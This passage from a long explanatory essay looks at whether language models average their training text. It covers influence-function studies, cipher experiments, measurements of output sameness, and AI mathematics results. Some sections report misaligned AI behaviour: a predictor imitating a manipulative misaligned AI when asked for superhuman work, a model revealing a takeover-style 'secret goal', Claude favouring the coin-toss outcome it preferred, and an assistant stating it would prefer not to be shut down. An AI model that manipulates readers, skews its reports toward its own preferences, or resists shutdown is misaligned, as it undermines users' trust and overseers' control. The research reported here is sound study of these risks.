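If training data can act as evidence about a source, so can a prompt. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues worked out what this would mean for safety if language models became very good predictors. They compared the collection of training text to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt specifies what the camera has seen so far, and the model infers what state of the world would produce such text and what would come next. The user can specify only what the camera sees, so a prompt can include the claim that a proof is correct without the proof being correct.

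A version of GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what an article with that title would have said. When the prompt presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. Changing the apparent source produced the better-looking result, but this was still only a prediction of what such a report would claim.

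The danger arises when someone asks for work beyond human ability. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 its players would most likely have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose people write 99.9% of documents and AI systems write 0.1%. Suppose also that one human document in a million meets some very high standard, compared with one AI document in a hundred. If a document meets the standard, the odds are about ten to one that an AI wrote it.

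A good predictor prompted for such a document would therefore write what an AI would probably write. If some of the AIs capable of the work would be misaligned, the predictor should sometimes imitate a misaligned one, perhaps including an attempt to manipulate the reader. This can happen even if the training data contains no such system, because the model only has to assign some probability to one having written the document. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because the researcher is trying to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do.

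They concluded that developers should try to make models predict humans doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. Otherwise the method would be safe only if future AI was likely to be safe anyway. But if developers ask for an implausible achievement in the present, the most probable explanation for it might also be a hidden AI.

Some behaviour of deployed models fits the first steps of this argument. Marks and colleagues report that when they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a "secret goal", the model gave making paperclips as the goal, which is the standard example in stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. They also cite a study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the original training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions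 of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

The later steps are more speculative. Requests for superhuman work are so rare in human text that even a model with excellent average predictions may handle them badly, for example by writing an ordinary person's failed attempt. The reversal curse shows that models can miss much simpler inferences.

It is also doubtful whether a post-trained model is still a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether their framework applied to models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training rewards answers for their quality, regardless of who might have written them, so a model could learn to solve a problem without first inferring what sort of author would solve it. However, Wang and colleagues found in experiments that reinforcement learning can also bring out a character already present in the model.

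Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user says that a coin toss will decide Claude's task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about half of the probability, as a predictor should, while the post-trained model favoured whichever outcome led to the task it preferred. The post-trained model could still be called a predictor of conversations in which coins land the way the Assistant would like, but only in a sense so flexible that it would fit almost any behaviour.

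## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the new examples, so they knew which data had changed the model. A large model's original training text contains too many documents for researchers to retrain the model without each one in turn. Instead, they trace an output by comparing it with counts of word sequences in that text or by estimating how much each document contributed. They can also check whether a model does better when the right answer is a likely piece of text.

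### Rules made from counts

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen aimed to match each of the model's predictions with a rule that counts what followed similar words in the training text. A rule uses up to seven of the preceding tokens, and can keep each one, ignore it, or accept any token in its place. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog".

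For each prediction on new stories, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely next token.

| Rules available | Agreement on the top token |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest recent sequence that occurs in training | 56.7% |
| Best rule that keeps the last few tokens | 65.6% |
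| Best rule that can also ignore tokens | 71.1% |
| Best rule that can also let any token fill a place | 78.0% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79%, and the figure for Wikipedia was 68%.

Only the fixed rule predicts the transformer's output in advance. In the other rows, Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, which can make a set of rules look better than it is. For example, if ten unrelated rules each agreed with the transformer 20% of the time, at least one would agree 89% of the time. Nguyen's rules overlap heavily, so the effect should be smaller, but adding a rule can never make the closest match worse. Nguyen therefore calls the results descriptive rather than explanatory, because an explanation would require knowing beforehand which rule applies.

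Even with a 78% match per token, a run of twenty tokens would match the chosen rules throughout less than 1% of the time if the remaining disagreements were independent. A match also doesn't favour either description of neural networks, because the share of times that "barked" followed "the", any word, and "dog" is both an average over training examples and an estimate of a conditional probability.

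In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used one formula for all of a model's predictions at a given point in training, rather than choosing a new rule for each prediction. The formula combined a word's overall frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They fitted it to 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentences that did not appear in the training data.

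Regardless of architecture, the models first learned how common each word was, then matched counts of longer and longer sequences. The formula fit best early in training, when it explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the log probabilities that a model gave to words. The fit then got worse, most of all in the largest models, but after the first steps of training the formula always explained at least half of the variation.

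Half is a lot for three simple statistics, but it doesn't show that the models were using them, because any good model of English will give higher probabilities to common words and familiar phrases. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the larger models improved on standard tests of ability during the phase when the formula fitted them less well. So the formula describes much of what a model predicts word by word, but probably misses much of what makes one model more capable than another.

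### Estimating what a document contributed

Influence functions are an older statistical method for estimating how a model would change if one training example were added or removed, without retraining it. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let z be the example. With N training examples, the estimated effect of adding z is

change in f ≈ −(1/N) · ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

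∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, so moving the parameters against it would improve the model's prediction of z. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, changing the parameters quickly raises the loss on other examples, so dividing by the curvature makes the estimated effect smaller. The dot product with ∇f then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the answer.

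We can apply this to the line f(x) = θx from the discussion of Domingos's theorem, where training on (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives θ = 1. For a new example (1, 2), the slope of the loss at θ = 1 is −1, and the total curvature from the first two examples is 1 + 4 = 5. Adding it should therefore raise θ by about 1/5 and the prediction at x = 10 from 10 to about 12. Actual retraining gives θ = 7/6 and a prediction of 11.67. The estimated effect of removing (2, 2) is zero, because the line already fits that point perfectly. This matches the earlier result of retraining without it, even though the example has a large weight in Domingos's formula.

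The formula assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which is rarely true of neural networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that in practice it approximates how the model would change if it had to fit z a little better while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. They expect the method to miss larger reorganisations, such as the formation of a new circuit. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to calculate, so they approximated it.

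Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, searching at least 10 million passages of training text for most of their results. In one test, an AI assistant had been asked to consent to being shut down and had replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply. One was about Israeli politics and included the claim that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is reluctant to let its crew leave, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influential passages generally shifted from sharing words with the output to sharing its themes as models grew larger, and text in one language could influence output in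 another.

Influence was also spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Adding a passage with an influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They concluded that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of passages.

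A model that averages its training examples would depend on many of them, and so would a model that infers a conditional distribution. Inferring a coin's bias from a thousand tosses, for example, uses every toss, but each affects the estimate only slightly. To tell the two descriptions apart, we need to know what the influential documents have in common with the model's answer.

### Facts and procedures

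Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how training documents influence a model's answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of the line between two points. The researchers ranked 5 million documents from the models' training data by their influence on these answers.

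| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The researchers counted a reasoning answer as present even if its steps were in separate documents. The documents that showed how to find a slope used code or mathematical notation, often with no numbers from the question. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show it either, so similar wording can't fully explain the correlation.

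This is evidence against the view that the models average stored answers. Suppose the slopes in the influential documents are 2 and 5, and the right answer to the new question is 7. No weighted average of 2 and 5 gives 7, but applying the method in those documents does. The result is still compatible with a weighted sum over training examples if the network has learned a suitable measure of similarity, as with the kernel machines that learned modular arithmetic. It also doesn't show that the models could invent a method, because the influential documents already contained one.

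Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the models might have copied their answers from documents outside the sample. The researchers think this unlikely, partly because many answers were in the sample but were not influential. That argument is fairly strong for arithmetic, where they found the answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 questions, but weaker for slopes and linear equations, where they found the answers to only three steps. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, but in the larger model, the researchers were surprised to find that the influence on reasoning was slightly more concentrated in the top documents.

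*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn language, code or mathematics better if they are first trained on abstract, structured data. That data can't supply facts or ready-made answers for those subjects, so whatever carries over must be more general. This supports the idea that models can learn procedures separately from content, though it doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's reasoning comes from learning this way.

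### Checking the estimates by retraining

All of these conclusions depend on influence functions identifying the right documents. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. This was partly due to approximating the Hessian and to fine-tuning that might not have converged. They argued that the more basic problem is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

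*DATE-LM* (2025) reported more positive results when it tested whether various attribution methods could find the training examples behind a factual answer. A simple search for shared words had often done better in earlier tests, but it could succeed in those tests through overlap in wording. When *DATE-LM* altered the facts consistently so that this overlap no longer helped, the attribution methods outperformed the word search.

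The most direct check is to remove some text and train the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence*, with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for the test cases that only the first model got right, since those cases presumably depended on the removed sentences.

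On average they did, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, while a search for shared words found sentences with the pattern every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were relevant in a less direct way, such as "The boy hurt his knee".

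Ruis and colleagues had found that factual answers depended on documents containing the answer. But in the model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned both of the things it connected, such as Paris and France. Another 66% mentioned just one. The model had learned about 660 of the facts with enough support in the text, and only 261 of those disappeared when it was trained without the sentences that mentioned both things. Some of the others may have survived because the filter missed sentences, such as those that referred to a person only as "she". But factual recall can also involve inference from related facts. Someone with a Polish name was probably born in Poland, and a model could learn this without ever reading where that person was born.

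In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report what may be the best test of what makes training text relevant. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in small transformers trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model without those sentences. For comparison, they also retrained it without 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

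Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for all 15 patterns in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. The loss was also bigger than when the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test were removed. The influential sentences shared slightly more words with the test than random ones did, but the difference in structure was much larger. They partly met the grammatical conditions for the pattern at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. The effect of each set was also fairly specific, since removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and 0.3 on the others.

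Dai and colleagues' result counts against the version of the averaging description in which a network compares texts by their words. If that version were right, removing the sentences with the most shared words should have done the most damage. Unlike most influence studies, theirs actually retrained the models. The largest losses were on patterns that the models hadn't learned well in the first place, so the size of the effect may differ in better models. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that has inferred a rule of grammar from one that adds up examples under a similarity measure based on grammar, and these may be two descriptions of the same network.

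Grosse and colleagues also found that a training passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt, though a human reader would expect it to have some. This is the reversal curse again, but in the original training instead of fine-tuning. Phrase order can matter this much even in larger models, which can respond to a theme across different wordings and languages.

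### When the right answer is unlikely text

Tasks where the likelihood of the answer shouldn't matter provide a different kind of evidence. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked models to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

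Many of the errors turned unusual sentences into ordinary ones. The correct answer to one message was "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) · p(output).

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. If the model decoded perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and the second factor wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the model gives "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "changed" a fit of 0.05, because one letter is slightly uncertain. If "changed" is a hundred times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence, it gets about 85% of the probability despite its much lower fit.

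One would expect these mistakes from an imperfect conditional model that falls back on what people usually write. A perfect conditional model should give nearly all the probability to the correct decoding. The mistakes don't look like averages of outputs either, since "changed" is a definite word rather than a compromise between candidates. They do make the model's output more average in the everyday sense of "typical".

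The models also did much better on common versions of a task. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which people often use online, but less than 3% of the time on each of the other shifts. This resembles the memorising predictor in the regression experiments, which could only choose among the tasks it had stored. Claude 3, however, did well on some rare shifts. Similarly, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

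These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it the same kinds of task in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. On the original tests, o1 performed almost equally well on common and rare tasks. For instance, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

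Small differences between common and rare tasks remained on harder versions. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 sorted them better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used many more reasoning tokens for the second-letter acronyms than for the ordinary ones, although it was almost equally accurate on both. A reasoning model may therefore use more tokens on a rare task even when it no longer makes more mistakes.

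Later work on ciphers shows the same pattern. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used a language model to write a general strategy for a task and included it in the prompt. This improved accuracy most on the less common shifts, perhaps because the strategy explained what to do when a letter moved past the end of the alphabet. It also helped some weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. If the models had been unable to do rare shifts at all, a better strategy should not have helped.

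In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model consistently preferred some shifts. A model's prior preferences determine its answer when the input contains no evidence for one.

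These results matter for originality because a new and correct idea is often unlikely text. A model can still produce one under Bayes' rule, but only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the idea's low starting probability. In the cipher example, checking the doubtful letter might reduce the fit of "changed" from 0.05 to 0.0001. The probability of "chanted" would then rise from about 15% to 99%, although the word would be just as unusual in that sentence as before.

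## Observed sameness in the output of deployed chatbots

Chatbots often give conventional answers, and they give different people much the same ones. For most users, this is the strongest evidence for Chiang's claim that language models average other writers' choices. Several groups have measured the effect, which is real, though some of the measurements exaggerate it.

### How similar the answers are

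Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared book reviews by people and by AI. They took ten reader reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled each review as positive or negative. The reader reviews were all positive for only 2.8% of the books. When given a plain request for a review, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only positive reviews.

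Averaging doesn't explain well why GPT-4 praised even the books that most readers disliked. The mean and the mode of readers' reviews of those books were both negative, so GPT-4's reviews matched neither. Wu and colleagues similarly note that the models emphasise a part of the distribution that isn't necessarily its mean.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet also wrote less varied code than humans. On 100 easy programming problems, their correct solutions to a problem were much more alike than correct human solutions were, and used fewer kinds of algorithms. But the models were more than twice as accurate as the average human programmer in the dataset, so some loss of variety may be acceptable.

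In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study of similarity between different models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

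These figures mean little without knowing how similar a varied set of answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about phone cases, however original they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained many of the original answers and compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some excess similarity to explain. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for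 the scale.)

Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of the crowdworkers' answers were AI-generated.

The most famous example is that models asked for a metaphor about time compare it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. That rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and a faithful model of human writing might do it often too. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

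Agreement between models isn't separate evidence of a problem, either. If two models matched the same human distribution perfectly, answers from different models would agree as often as answers from the same model. Among answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river. If every model used it at that rate, any two of these answers would both use it 72% of the time, whether they came from the same model or different ones.

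### Incomes with too little variance

In one study, a chatbot seems to have produced literal averages. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey. When they gave it only each person's age, race and gender, the predictions varied far less than the real incomes. Adding occupation increased the variance, and adding five past incomes brought it closer still to that of the real incomes.

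This is what a good forecaster would do. Suppose people fall into two equally large groups, with average incomes of $30,000 and $50,000, and that incomes within each group have a standard deviation of $20,000. In thousands of dollars, the total variance is

100 (between the groups) + 400 (within the groups) = 500.

Someone who knows only a person's group minimises squared error by guessing 30 or 50. Those guesses have a variance of 100, a fifth of the real variance, even though no better guesses are possible from the group alone. If occupation explained half of the variation within the groups, the best guesses using both would have a variance of 300.

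If a model sampled incomes from the right conditional distribution, their total variance would be 500 at every level of detail, because extra information only moves variance from within groups to between them. The variance of ChatGPT's answers rose with the amount of detail, so it was giving something close to a best guess for each kind of person. That is a reasonable response to a request for a prediction, and a mistake only if someone treats the predictions as a simulated population. The guesses could have been means, medians or modes, since all three would reduce the variance.

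Xie and Xie found a similar pattern in text. They had ChatGPT write 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from the subject, the title, a summary or the full original abstract. The results were least varied when ChatGPT had only the subject, and approached the variety of the originals only when it had the full abstract to polish. Vague prompts therefore account for some of the sameness users notice, because people who type the same short request leave the same details for the model to fill in.

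They go further and call the loss of variance inevitable, partly because a model has finitely many parameters while human life is endlessly varied. I don't find this convincing. A bell curve has only two parameters but can match any variance. A model with limited capacity will get some details of a distribution wrong, but it could produce too much variety as easily as too little.

Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. Fine-tuning on enough real survey answers brought all four close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more alike than people's, while others' were less alike. Fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

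### Base models and their post-trained versions

Any sameness that comes from modelling human text should already be present in base models. In the book review experiment, most of the sameness appeared only after fine-tuning. The base model Llama-2 wrote only positive reviews for 5.9% of the books, close to the readers' 2.8%. The figure was 44.7% for Vicuna, which is Llama-2 fine-tuned on examples, and 82.1% for Llama-2-chat, which was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

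Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a simpler task. They told models to choose among a few options with given probabilities, repeated the request 200 times, and measured the error as total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families had average errors of about 0.2. Their instruction-tuned versions had errors of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. In another family, OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on code, without instructions, did not increase the error.

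Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Three versions share the same base model. *Think* learned to reason from solutions written by two other AI models. *Instruct* started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources. *RL-Zero* went straight to reinforcement learning, without the examples or the preference training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

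| Version | Base model's diversity left after fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

For creative writing, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Their wording often became more varied while their range of ideas narrowed, so a test that only counted repeated phrases would have missed the change.

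Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, and between 57% and 64% remained in mathematics. Less than 10% remained on one of the two programming tests, so nearly all the lost variety there had come from wrong programs. Low temperature helped the chess models in the same way, by removing mistakes, and it has the same weakness. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception.

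Post-training doesn't explain all of the sameness. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, simulated groups of people with ten open models. In one task, the simulated people chose which of 88 colours went best with words such as "chalk" or "obligation". Models trained on human or AI preferences were mostly no more varied than their counterparts without that training, though the Gemma models were a partial exception. But none of the models, with or without preference training, matched the variety of real people. Jang and colleagues' base models also failed on the two more complicated distributions tested.

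### One answer instead of a compromise

Jang and colleagues' experiments also show output narrowing to one of the allowed answers rather than to their average. In one, they told GPT-4o to choose 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It answered 1 in all 200 trials. A system that averaged its possible outputs would have answered 3, and a faithful sampler would have produced about a hundred 1s and a hundred 5s.

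When asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o always chose A. When the probabilities were swapped, it always chose B. So GPT-4o used the probabilities in the instruction only to find the most likely option, and its output was the mode of the requested distribution rather than the mean.

GPT-4o could still describe the distributions accurately when asked for all the probabilities at once. This shows little, since the prompt had just stated them, but Jang and colleagues found a similar gap with real opinions. They took 100 questions from American surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people. In a check with 50 repeated calls, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. The distributions of the simulated people's answers had an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked directly how the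 public would answer.

The post-trained model therefore retains much information about how opinions vary, although its individual answers don't reflect it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has learned only an average. It is consistent with a model that learned a distribution and then learned to give the most probable answer.

### What makes the output narrow

Low temperature can't be the main cause of the sameness in these experiments, although companies often set it below 1 to make answers more reliable. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 (though they also cut off the least likely tokens), and Karouzos and colleagues used the same temperature for the base model as for the models derived from it. Raising the temperature doesn't restore the variety either. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave its most likely option more than a million times the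 probability of the next one. Restoring a 70–30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and the maximum available was 2. At a temperature of 1.5, with no tokens cut off, only about half of Llama-2-chat's book reviews were coherent enough for Wu and colleagues to use.

Preference training is a more likely cause of this sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, and that training amplifies this preference. To test whether raters have this preference, they examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that had the higher probability under a base model.

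The second part follows because ideal preference training multiplies each base-model probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the reward r is the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, q₀. The result is then

q(y|x) ∝ q₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β).

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's distribution at a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β). The temperature is 0.5 when α equals β. It is 0.2 when α is four times β, which turns the 60–40 split in the running example into 88–12. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at about 0.6, but the effect also depends on β, which developers choose. A slight preference for familiar answers among raters could therefore make the model produce those answers much more often, especially for jokes and stories, where many answers are equally good.

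Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because Think lost most of its variety before that stage began. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy makes a model about as varied as its examples, and Think's examples came from only two AI models. When Instruct trained on examples from more sources, much of the lost variety returned. The conditional description still holds here, but the model has learned the distribution of a narrow set of AI-written answers instead of human text.

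The same process may explain why chatbots repeat some oddly specific details. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and people called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety but preference training reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that both accounts can be right, since which training stage reduces variety the most depends on the data.

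Similarity between companies' models could have the same causes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from each other's models, but they have not established the cause.

### Asking for more than one answer

If a post-trained model gives the most typical answer to any request, changing the request might produce more variety. A typical list of jokes, for example, contains several different ones. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the one about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. A single request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different jokes.

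In creative writing, the *Verbalized Sampling* method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Asking for probabilities may not be what helps, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well or better. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the valid answers in up to 100 attempts when asked this way, and 78% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

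Rewording a request for a single answer helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective ones cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. Asking Llama-2-chat for a review in the style of a particular person also helped only partly, cutting the share of books with only positive reviews from 82% to 58%. In the colour experiment, adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than describing a person did.

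For simulated surveys, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36, which was still much higher than GPT-4o's error when it described the whole distribution.

Developers have a practical reason to fix this sameness during training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing its attempts at a task, and there is little to compare if every attempt is a version of the same solution. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to train models to give different kinds of answer on demand, and reports that this kept their attempts at mathematics and programming problems more varied during reinforcement learning.

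### The product people use

The complaint that chatbots tell similar stories is fair as a criticism of the product, even though the base model was much more varied. People who make it may never have used a base model. They see the post-trained product, and its stories are alike whether the cause is averaging, preference training or a narrow set of examples. The remedies only partly address the complaint, because they depend on users knowing to ask for a list, and most people who want a joke ask for just one.

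Companies can't simply offer the base model instead. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, it answered 56% of school-level mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety but scored between 50% and 61% on the same problems.

For stories, the trade-off is between quality and variety. An AI judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they were much more like one another. Someone who asks for one bedtime story probably gets a better one from the post-trained model and can't tell that other parents got nearly the same story, but a magazine editor who receives hundreds of submissions written with the same chatbot will quickly notice the similarity.

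## New results in mathematics and research

A chatbot that tells everyone the same bedtime story might still solve an open problem. Mathematics is a good place to look for such cases, because a correct answer to an open question can't have been in the training data, and people can check it by hand or with a proof-checking program. AI systems settled many open questions in the second half of 2026, but the answers varied a good deal in how much they added to existing ideas.

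### An operator without invariant subspaces

A linear operator is a transformation of a space that respects addition and scaling, such as a rotation. Rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis moves most lines through the origin, but it maps the axis and the horizontal plane to themselves. These are invariant subspaces, and mathematicians use them to break a complicated operator into simpler ones.

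With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, every operator has an invariant line, meaning a line that it maps into itself. In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have none. For example, ℓ² is the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The operator that shifts each list one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no invariant line. It still has an invariant subspace, the lists that start with zero, because shifting such a list gives another one. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A bounded operator never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains its own limits.

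Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on a Spanish mathematics blog, recounts the history. Mathematicians proved that the answer was yes for several classes of operator, and in the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. The problem stayed open for Hilbert spaces such as ℓ². In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when a gap was found a few days later. Enflo (2023), in *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces*, also argued that the answer was yes.

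The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs a bounded operator on ℓ² with no such subspace. An internal research model had found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and helped improve the writing.

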